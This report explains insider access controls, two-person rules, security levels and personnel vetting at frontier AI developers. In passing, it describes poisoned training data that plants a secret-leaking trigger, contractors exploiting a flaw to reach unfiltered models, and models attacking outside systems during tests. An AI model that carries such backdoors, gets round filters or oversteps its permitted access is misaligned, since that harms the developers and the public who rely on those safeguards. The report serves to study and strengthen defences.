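# Access rights for employees, contractors and seconded staff at frontier AI developers

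## Who counts as an insider and what there is to reach

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Access rights at such a company determine which of the people working for it may use a model before release, copy its files, read research code or enter a secure room. Many of these people are not its employees. Some work for suppliers and some for governments, and a person's employer does not reliably indicate what they can access.

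An invented week at one developer shows the range of insiders and what each can reach. A staff researcher spends the week adjusting an unreleased model. She reads the code that trained it, runs experiments on it and hears over lunch why another team's approach failed. A contract data worker, paid hourly by an agency, grades several hundred of the same model's answers in a browser at home. In a data centre owned by a cloud company, a technician replaces a failed drive in the machines that run the model. He has no account on the developer's systems and doesn't know which model the machines run. A civil servant seconded from a ministry reads the results of tests of the model's hacking ability, then attends the meeting about them.

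The data worker is a contractor, someone who works for the developer under a contract for services, or for a firm that holds one, without being on the developer's payroll. The civil servant is a secondee, who works inside one organisation while still employed by another. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. The data worker, civil servant, researcher and technician are all insiders under this definition. CISA does not list secondees among its examples, which include vendors, custodians and repair staff, but anyone with a badge and a laptop from the host organisation fits the definition.

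The U.S. Department of Commerce uses a narrower definition, a person within an organisation who has access to its information, facilities and personnel, which leaves out people who have left. An engineer who resigns loses her account but still knows what she learned on the job. The narrower definition is more convenient for rules about granting access, so "insider" below means anyone with current authorised access to a developer's systems, premises or secrets, whoever employs them. People who have left are called "former staff".

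An insider can cause harm without intending to. CISA distinguishes carelessness, such as letting a stranger follow through a secure door, from honest mistakes, such as mistyping an email address, and from deliberate theft, sabotage or espionage. Even an insider who acts deliberately may have been deceived. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, points out that a spy need not tell a recruit who they work for and can fit the story to the recruit's beliefs. For example, a spy might approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and claim to want to slow it down.

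AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now hold credentials too. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that government agencies should treat AI models with privileged access as insider risks. Most existing insider-risk policies use the term "a person", and the rules on hiring, vetting and nationality that make up the rest of this subject apply only to people.

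### What there is to reach

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer being able to monitor its use, cut off a user or recall the copy. A thief also avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model. RAND cites 2024 figures of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments) once the model exists. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fill, which RAND considers harder to protect than the weights and perhaps possible to infer from them.

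An internal model is one that staff use before release, or in a version with fewer safeguards than the public one. The danger is that an insider could misuse it without stealing anything, by asking for help that the public version would refuse. For sufficiently capable models, RAND advises against having any separate interface that bypasses the usual limits and monitoring. An internal model with its safeguards off and nobody checking the logs is such an interface.

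Training code and research ideas contain the knowledge needed to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen model is useful at once but becomes outdated, while a stolen method keeps its value across several generations of models. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour. A rival that had obtained this method before publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. It would still have needed chips, data and engineers,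 and a thief without them would have to sell the method to somebody better equipped.

Someone with permission to change code could also sabotage it, ruining a training run or planting a hidden flaw in the model. CISA counts deleting code to disrupt normal operations as sabotage. The contract data worker could sabotage a model without seeing the code. RAND lists data annotations, the labels that people attach to training examples, among the things an attacker might corrupt, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe poisoned training data that makes a finished model reveal secrets when an outsider sends the right trigger. Both studies focus on theft and largely leave sabotage aside, so their protective measures deal more with who should be able to copy a model than with who should be able to alter one.

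Results of tests on weapons or hacking are a smaller file, but their sensitivity is harder to judge. Developers test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the results may record which ways of questioning the model worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that prompting and fine-tuning methods are cheap to apply. Such methods could let a small team get more out of a model that anyone can download. A leaked test report might serve as instructions, or it might only embarrass the company or show a competitor how far along it is. The harm depends on how much of the method the report contains.

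Customer data means the questions, documents and code that people and firms send to the developer's models. Insider access to this data can lead to exposure of people's private lives or theft of a client's trade secrets, as at any company that holds other people's files. An employee investigating a complaint may have good reason to open one conversation but not another.

Insiders may also have access to rooms. Some contain machines, but even in an ordinary meeting room, a person with no account on any system can learn a good deal from conversations, whiteboards and screens. Participants in the workshop behind the second RAND study thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the design underlying modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Working from home creates the same exposure there. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates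 Insider Threat Guide*, CISA's revised guide to insider threats gives more space to hybrid and remote work because both change how far an organisation controls physical and digital access.

### Permission, need and the second person

Authorisation is an organisation's decision that a particular person may do a particular thing with a particular asset. Using a model, reading its weights, changing them and copying them each require separate permission. Permission to see something does not include permission to pass it on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class an insider as acting without authorisation if he hands over ideas he was entitled to read.

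Least privilege is the principle that a person gets only the access their current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages, because an access token gave access to far more than its creators intended. The case, which RAND lists as a configuration error, shows that people can violate least privilege without meaning any harm.

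The need-to-know principle applies the same idea to information. A person learns a secret only if their work requires it, however senior or trusted they are. A technician who has to open a rack in the data centre, for example, does not need to know what runs on it.

Experts disagree about how many people need access to the weights. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run arbitrary code on them through a channel that limits output, at most 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. These benchmarks do not describe practice at any named company. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

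The two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive action. RAND would apply it to changes in security-relevant code, with no override for emergencies, and would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. The rule stops a lone thief and catches some mistakes. It does little against two insiders who collude, and it can't stop an authorised person from passing on what they remember.

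### Five levels of security

RAND grades security by the attacker it should stop, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to research ideas. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, roughly one person with some skill, a few days and up to $1,000. SL2 should stop most professional opportunists, meaning a capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 is for insiders and for criminal syndicates on the scale of ten experienced professionals with months and $1 million. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which RAND equates to a hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's infrastructure. SL5 is for the most capable states' few top-priority operations, with perhaps a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

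RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. The SL2 threat model leaves them out, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so meeting SL2 does not show that a developer is protected against its own staff. SL3 groups insiders with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same. An insider has less money and skill than a gang but starts with inside access. A state can also recruit or plant an insider, and that attacker belongs to SL4 or SL5.

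RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold against everybody, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach. The SL5 Task Force's undated page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, also says that current best practice at frontier developers falls below SL5. The group exists to make SL5 attainable and is drafting a technical standard for it.

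### Locking up a file and locking up an idea

Weights are easier to protect because they are very large, on the order of terabytes for a frontier model, and because hardly anyone who uses them needs to read them directly. Data workers send text to the model and get text back, and most researchers can also work through a restricted interface. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a few servers, ban copies on laptops (an SL2 measure) and stop even authorised users from reading the file directly (an SL3 measure).

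Much of the protection comes from the size of the weights. RAND describes an arrangement in which researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but only 400 kilobytes of data an hour can leave it. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so extracting a one-terabyte model would take some 285 years. Because a thief might need only a compressed copy or part of the model, RAND recommends assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, extraction would still take more than 28 years. The weak point is forgotten copies, such as a file left over from training or a duplicate that a researcher meant to delete.

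This kind of limit does not protect ideas, because a new training trick may fit in a few lines, which would get through a 400-kilobyte limit in the first second. Some of the most important ideas are among the smallest. An idea also exists in code, on laptops, in chat messages and slides, and in the memory of everyone who worked on it or attended the presentation. More people need access to it, too, because engineers cannot apply a method they have not heard of. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend.

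The study lists 44 ways to steal research ideas. Six of them were not in the earlier work on weights, including reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation and approaching former employees. The 20 experts ranked human intelligence, meaning spies and the people they cultivate or plant, as the leading threat. They were judging feasibility rather than counting thefts, so the ranking is only informed opinion, though it fits the nature of research ideas.

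Ideas cannot be kept in one place, so the study's remedy is compartmentalisation, which divides the people who work on them. At SL2, teams limit sensitive work to those who need it, mostly by habit. SL3 adds named compartments, each with its own list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. At SL4, encryption separates the compartments, access to the most sensitive ideas requires two people, and no single insider should be able to assemble the whole set. SL5 forbids anyone to work in two of the top compartments, bans remote work on the protected ideas, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site.

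Access restrictions hurt research more than most work because progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas. The experts generally disputed neither this harm nor the need for security, but they disagreed over whether a given company's ideas justified strict measures. Most specialists with an intelligence background thought shielded and soundproofed rooms were essential for protection against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted the rooms were worth the money.

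A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for SL4 for its weights but stays at SL2 for its ideas because it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted. The opposite choice makes less sense because weights reveal some of the methods that produced them, so protecting the ideas requires protecting the weights.

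## How access to models and weights is divided, granted and withdrawn

A person working on a model may need to send it questions, train it further, read its weights or change the safeguards around it. Each of these allows a different kind of harm, and few jobs require all of them. A developer that follows least privilege therefore grants each kind of access separately.

### Four grades of access to a model

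Querying, the level of access most insiders need, means sending text to a model and getting text back. In August 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's staff made heavy use of an unreleased model, known only as Model 2. Someone who can only query such a model cannot copy its weights, but they can misuse it directly, or collect its answers in bulk and train a cheaper imitation on them, a technique called distillation.

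The harm a query can do depends on the safeguards in front of the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are separate programs that read the traffic and block some of it. Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Two people querying the same weights can therefore have different access, so a permission should name the safeguards as well as the model.

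Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. The person doing it may never see the weights, because they can upload examples and let the system produce the altered model. Those examples can teach the model to stop refusing requests. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, that fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to remove. It doubted that a model could pass its misuse tests if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation. Anyone who grants fine-tuning access also has to decide who may query the altered model.

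Staff need to read the weights, or run code that reads them, to train a model, operate it or study its internal workings. The harm from this grade of access is the hardest to undo, because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

Changing safeguards means altering the classifiers, the rules they apply or the settings that determine whose traffic passes through them. An engineer can do this without touching the weights, and it affects what other people can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case, based on the company's own risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms where people rate and test its models, because a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million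 exchanges.

Anthropic also deliberately exempts some customers from its filters, but much more narrowly. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. It then lifts certain classifier actions for that organisation, continues to monitor it and reserves the right to turn the filters back on.

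Someone who needs one of the four grades of access does not necessarily need the others. For example, engineers who alter classifiers and researchers who read the weights do not need each other's permissions. If one "senior researcher" role carried all four permissions, someone who stole a single account could remove a safeguard, misuse the unprotected model and copy it.

### From request to withdrawal

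Suppose a researcher wants to study how an unreleased model represents deception, and her experiment has to read the weights. Under the procedure Anthropic described in May 2025, she would authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The key stops a thief who has only her password, but a more likely problem is that she asks for too much access. She can't be sure which files the experiment will need, and she would have to wait again if she made a second request, so she has reason to ask for the whole directory.

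The approver should check that the task is real and that the access fits it. This check fails when approval becomes a habit, which is a risk because refusing delays a colleague and requires an explanation, while agreeing takes a few seconds and rarely has consequences for the approver. A teammate understands the experiment but may owe the researcher a favour, while someone from another team is more independent but may not be able to judge the justification.

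Anthropic's permission lasts for a limited period and then expires automatically. This is reliable because nobody has to remember to revoke access, but it is a poor fit for work that outlasts the permission, such as a training run that continues for weeks. The usual solution is to give the job its own long-lived credentials, which anyone who controls the job can then use. Other exceptions accumulate as teams face deadlines. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do.

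While access is in use, the danger is that it extends beyond the task. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program call a model. The Next Web reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took weights or reached customer data. An ordinary API key works for whoever holds it, so checking only the key doesn't establish whether the holder's job requires that model.

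Logs record who did what, but they often depend on the systems they are supposed to monitor. The setting that disabled Anthropic's filters also disabled the recording of suspicious traffic. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping logs on a separate system and letting only people without access to the weights change them.

People or software then have to review the logs. Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the eleven unfiltered months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest were attempts to test the model's defences. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the conversations from those months, provided that the model missed few risky ones. But the review was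 possible only because the raw transcripts had survived, and some of the messages were reviewed almost a year late.

The last step is withdrawing access. When the researcher moves to another team, her new manager asks for the access she now needs, but nobody has as strong a reason to remove her old access. People who change roles several times can end up with more access than anyone chose to give them. When she leaves the company, closing her main account is easy, but it is harder to find what doesn't depend on that account, such as API keys she created, passwords her team shared, jobs that run under her credentials and copies she made for an experiment. When a contractor leaves, the agency may know before the developer does, which can delay withdrawal.

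Automatic expiry limits the damage from all of these. Periodic reviews, in which managers must justify each remaining right, catch some of the problems that expiry misses.

### What developers say they do

Of the three companies discussed here, Anthropic has published the most detailed account. It activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3, although both deal with similar attackers. The company described the two-person approval for weights as one of more than 100 new security controls. Other controls allow only approved software to run on staff laptops, require extra review and a cryptographic signature for some code changes, and tie digital access to a person's role. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights.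 It called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles.

This account comes from the company. Anthropic holds certifications that required outside audits, including ISO 27001 for information security, but these cover a company's general security management and do not establish that a particular insider who tried to copy the weights would fail. A published control can also be missing from a system that nobody thought to include. The gap in the biological filters opened in the same month that Anthropic announced them as central to its protections.

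Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated May 2025, divides insiders into two classes. Basic insiders have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. Sophisticated insiders have persistent access or can request time-limited access. The classes depend only on access, not on skill as their names suggest, so a salesperson with expert hacking skills but no such access is a basic insider.

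Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated insiders, and any insider compromised by a state, from the scope of ASL-3. It therefore does not claim that the standard will stop the people best placed to steal the weights, although two-person approval does apply to them and should make theft harder. Anthropic can extend the standard's coverage without new technology by removing people's right to request access, because under its definitions everyone who loses that right becomes a basic insider. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* discusses a separate dispute over whether the standard covers cloud companies' staff.

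Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, it promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but the main text no longer uses the two classes. The policy covers insiders mainly at a later threshold, when AI could replace the company's entire research staff or has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that point be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the most access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy and controls on every employee and contractor, including the chief executive.

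That recommendation is addressed to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It plans instead to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, among other things. This is considerably more modest, because logs may reveal that an executive has bypassed a safeguard but do not prevent it.

The same policy sets levels of access to documents. Anthropic commits to giving its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to all "regular-clearance" staff, a company label unrelated to government security clearance. Wider circulation makes a leak more likely, but it also lets more employees notice if the public version is misleading.

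In August 2026, after incidents in which its models had attacked outside systems during tests, Anthropic described controls it was still building to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards than intended (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). A good approval process would not catch this error, because the employee is allowed to run the agent and has only chosen the wrong configuration.

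The best-known account of how OpenAI tightened its controls in 2025 comes from the Financial Times, which reported that July that the company had moved some of its technology onto offline computers, introduced fingerprint scans for parts of its offices and blocked internet connections by default. Under a practice called "information tenting", staff could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues admitted to the same "tent". The measures resemble the compartments that RAND recommends for research ideas. A newspaper account is weaker evidence than a published standard in one respect, because outsiders cannot hold the company to it, but it may be closer to what employees experience.

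The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines levels of dangerous capability, for example in hacking or in automating AI research, and recommends a degree of security for each that roughly matches one of RAND's levels. These recommendations reflect how strong an attacker the company thinks it should withstand, but the framework does not specify which employees can query, fine-tune or copy a given model.

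### The SL5 Standard

The most demanding public design for access controls, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, is still a draft. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 for the SL5 Task Force in March 2026. It supplements a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and covers only measures that take years to prepare. The aim is for developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed but, according to the draft, do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

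The design places isolated weight enclaves inside a larger network, the SL5 network, which is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Staff use the SL5 network for research and experiments. The enclaves hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Only code that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write or try out code there interactively. Each enclave stays within one building, and no network cable may directly link two enclaves.

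As in RAND's proposal, hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and the limit holds even if every alarm fails. The draft sets no number, because the right limit depends on the attacker and the size of the model. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the useful output, and a busy model produces a lot of output. At about four characters per token, RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would let out about 100,000 tokens an hour, roughly the length of a novel. That is very little for a company whose models do much of its research.

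To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, combining results into summaries, or moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave. A developer could also send out only a high-level plan and have a less capable model carry out the details. Anything over the limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

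Under the proposal, operations on the weights would need two authorised people, at least one of them a custodian. Custodians hold SenL-5, the highest grade in the Task Force's private vetting scheme. The proposal presents dual authorisation partly as a way to compensate for weak vetting, since a company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. It favours technical enforcement, such as splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. The underlying NIST text adds that organisations should consider rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

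Two-person control also applies to the premises. Every point of access to the SL5 network must be in a "Red Zone", a shielded area without wireless devices, where two authorised people must be present at all times. Custodians may enter unescorted, but everyone else, including suppliers and people one grade below custodian, needs a custodian's continuous escort.

Most of the draft's access control section covers incoming data. A poisoned training file could sabotage a model without any insider's help, so all outside data would stay in a physically separate staging area until automated screening cleared it. People would review anything the screening flagged. The draft acknowledges that no current method reliably detects files poisoned by a skilled attacker.

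The personnel section ties access to the position. A developer would assign a sensitivity level to every job and review it each year, or whenever the duties or access requirements changed significantly. Employees would sign an access agreement before receiving access, then again at least once a year and whenever their level changed, up or down. Anyone moving to a job with a higher level would also undergo new checks. Custodians would accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company could suspend someone's access if it saw signs of risk, but the section does not explain how to withdraw access from people who leave or move to less sensitive work. NIST's full catalogue has separate controls for transfers and departures, which a developer adopting the draft would have to add.

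### How much a second person helps

An illustrative calculation shows why a developer might both reduce the number of people with access and require two of them to act together. Suppose that each person with access is compromised with probability *p* = 0.001, independently of the others. The figure is invented, and "compromised" covers a spy, a bribed employee and someone whose account an attacker controls. The chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised is

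1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To defeat a two-person rule, an attacker needs at least two. That chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |

The two-person rule cuts the risk by a little more than half in a group of 1,000 people, and by a factor of about 40 in a group of 50, the maximum RAND suggests for direct work with the weights. A second approver reduces the risk far more in a small group because a large one probably contains a second compromised person.

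The custodian requirement in the SL5 draft has some of the same effect without shrinking the whole group. If 10 of the 1,000 people are custodians and one of them must take part in every operation, the attacker needs a compromised custodian and at least one other compromised person. The chance of that is about 0.6%, compared with 26% when any two people are enough.

These figures assume that each person is compromised independently of the others, which is doubtful for several reasons. An agent who has recruited one employee can ask for an introduction to a friend. A round of dismissals or a controversial contract may turn several people against the company at once. One malicious software update can compromise many laptops. If the first compromised person in the group of 50 had a one-in-ten chance of bringing in a second, the risk of two people being compromised would be at least 0.5%, about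 four times the figure in the table.

The two-person rule can also fail with only one compromised person, if the approver is honest but careless or if the requester is the approver's boss. In other ways the calculation is too pessimistic, because two compromised people may work for different states and never discover each other, or may both lack the right to approve. The probability of compromise also differs between people, since an attacker will concentrate on those whose access is worth having. The percentages are therefore not estimates of the risk at any developer.

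### The cost in research speed

Every approval takes time from both the approver and the requester. Suppose 50 researchers each make four requests a week, and each request takes the approver five minutes and keeps the requester waiting for half an hour. The approvers would together spend about 17 hours a week on requests, and the researchers would wait for a total of 100 hours, or 5% of their combined time if they work 40-hour weeks. Some of that waiting is harmless because the researchers can do something else. The delay does more harm when an experiment fails at night and nobody is awake to approve the next attempt.

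Developers can reduce how much access controls slow work by applying the strictest rules to as few actions as possible. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, and states, without giving a measurement, that its new controls on code have not significantly slowed its engineers. An attacker may be able to deceive a model that helps make access decisions, which is a reason not to use one to review changes to the most important files.

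SL5 would impose a much heavier burden, which Thiergart and colleagues describe but do not quantify. The ban on interactive coding would most affect people who study a model's internal workings, because they have to run their code inside an enclave and often choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Under the draft, every new piece of code would have to be tested and signed before it could run. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because the sites would need to exchange more data than the limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that updates could instead be carried between buildings on physical media once a day.

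The escort rule may be even harder to work under. All work on the SL5 network happens in Red Zones, where a custodian must accompany anyone who is not a custodian. A developer with hundreds of researchers would have to assign many custodians as escorts or make most of its researchers custodians. Making most researchers custodians would recreate the large group of highly trusted people that the enclaves were meant to make unnecessary.

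## Vetting and security clearances

Two-person approval and escorts work only if most of the people who approve and escort are honest. Developers try to judge honesty through vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history, finances and contacts before and during access. Most technology companies check little more than criminal records and past employment. Governments investigate far more deeply before they grant a security clearance, which allows a person to see classified information. Several proposals would bring some of these deeper checks to AI developers.

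### How a US clearance works

Suppose a US agency hires a developer to adapt a model for classified work, and one of the developer's engineers must read classified files to do it. She cannot apply for a clearance on her own. According to a separate RAND report, on federal personnel vetting, an applicant needs a government agency's sponsorship and official duties that require classified information. The developer also needs a facility clearance to handle classified material, which an agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor. Officials look at who owns and controls the company, and some of its senior managers need clearances too. The developer can then nominate the engineer for a clearance under the contract.

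An applicant for a US security clearance fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about their past homes and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, drug use and arrests. A deliberate lie on the form is a federal crime. Investigators compare the answers with official records, take the applicant's fingerprints and, for higher clearance levels, interview the applicant and people who know them. Some posts also require a polygraph test. The investigation also covers mental health treatment and social media, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

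A government adjudicator then decides, using the guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4). ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) explain that a presidential order makes the Director of National Intelligence the government's Security Executive Agent. The 13 guidelines include foreign influence, foreign preference, finances, criminal conduct, alcohol, drugs and computer misuse. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that may reduce it. Large unpaid debts would count against the engineer, for example, but less so if they came from a medical emergency and she was repaying them.

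The adjudicator weighs all of this and resolves any remaining doubt in favour of national security. An applicant can therefore fail without having done anything wrong, for example because a close relative works for a foreign government. A contractor's employee who fails normally receives the reasons in writing and can contest them at a hearing.

Checks continue after a clearance is granted. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research site, every clearance holder automatically enters continuous vetting, in which software repeatedly searches government and commercial databases. The lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* requires holders to report certain events in their own lives, and to report on anyone they know who holds or is applying for a Department of Energy clearance. Holders who fail to make a required report may lose their clearance.

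### Why a developer cannot clear its whole staff

Most people at a frontier developer never need classified information. Model weights and research code are company secrets, and working with them does not create the official need that a clearance requires. A government contract creates that need only for the people who work on it.

Citizenship is another obstacle. Under a Department of Defense directive on clearances in the private sector, non-citizen immigrants can hold only a "limited access authorization", not a clearance. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that in July 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who could not hold a clearance must be lower, because the figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Even so, requiring clearances would exclude many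 of the people a developer most wants to hire.

A security clearance gives its holder no right to anything the developer owns. Even within government, cleared people remain subject to the need-to-know principle. A cleared engineer still needs the developer's permission to read model weights, and the developer may refuse her while giving an uncleared colleague full access. Her clearance shows that investigators found nothing they considered disqualifying. But her employer learns only the outcome of the investigation, and the adjudicator assessed whether she could be trusted with government secrets, not with files a rival company might buy.

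A developer still benefits from having some cleared staff. Gekker and colleagues point out that companies need them to bid for classified contracts and to receive classified intelligence about threats, including threats to the company. That intelligence can be awkward to act on. For example, a cleared head of security who learns that a foreign service is cultivating someone on a particular team may not be able to tell the team's uncleared manager.

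Britain's system is similar. An individual needs a sponsor. The main clearance levels are Security Check, for regular work with secret material, and Developed Vetting, for regular work with top secret material. A company can obtain a Facility Security Clearance. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021) sets standards for how companies manage their people, including screening before government vetting, monitoring, disciplinary practice and security culture.

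British checks are slow and infrequent. *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin for RUSI, a London defence think tank, notes that officials need not formally review a Security Check for ten years, or Developed Vetting for seven. Backlogs often make the gap longer. In 2023 the National Audit Office criticised the government's vetting body for sustained poor performance, which it blamed partly on old computer systems.

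### The five SenL grades

The SL5 Task Force's private vetting scheme is meant to match a government clearance as closely as a company can. It would assign each job one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the job's access to protected models and critical security systems. It would also assign levels to suppliers' staff who work on critical components.

The full rules are in a separate document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, which the draft SL5 standard cites as a November 2025 publication on the Task Force's website. In the standard, Thiergart and colleagues specify who belongs in the lowest and highest grades and outline the conditions for all five.

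| Grade | Who falls in it | Checks | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Staff with baseline corporate access | Disclosure form, with rescreening every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Staff with more sensitive access than SenL-1 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
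| SenL-3 | Staff with more sensitive access than SenL-2 | Disclosure form | More intensive than SenL-2 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Staff with more sensitive access than SenL-3 | Disclosure form, plus verified interviews with the person and referees | More intensive than SenL-3 | Also give notice of travel and acknowledge the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of model weights | As for SenL-4, with rescreening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of their use of compartmented systems | Also follow custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving |

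Rescreening is more frequent at higher grades, and a warning sign from monitoring can trigger it early. A new employee could start work before the checks finish, but only under extra safeguards specified in the framework document.

Everyone from SenL-1 upwards would complete the disclosure form, a "Private SF-86" modelled on the government questionnaire. Just Security recommends that developers check most foreign employees only for their immigration status and against government lists of restricted persons. Employees who query unreleased models, or test them for weapons or hacking ability, would also answer questions about travel, business and personal ties to certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face an inquiry based on SEAD-4, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. These recommendations address deemed exports, the release of controlled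 technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, so they are not a complete plan against insiders.

The lighter approach spares staff embarrassment and also has a security advantage. A developer that collected a full disclosure form from every employee would hold records of their debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, which a foreign intelligence service would want when choosing whom to approach. The US government lost such records in a breach of its Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015, which exposed background-investigation data on about 21.5 million people. However, someone who joined in a minor role may later ask for sensitive access, and a full form from the start would give the developer earlier answers to compare with the new ones.

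A private form is also weaker than the SF-86. The developer can check the answers only against sources a company may lawfully use, which exclude intelligence files. An applicant who lies risks losing the job but does not face the federal charge that lying on an SF-86 can bring. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled what would count as equivalent screening for people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad. They are also unsure whether the monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws.

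They doubt that private vetting can be enough for SL5, and suggest that developers may need government help. One route is a classified contract, which would give some staff the official need for a clearance. Another is for agencies to share what they know about threats. The most ambitious is a new law giving the government authority to take part in vetting for unclassified work. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5 that includes personnel security.

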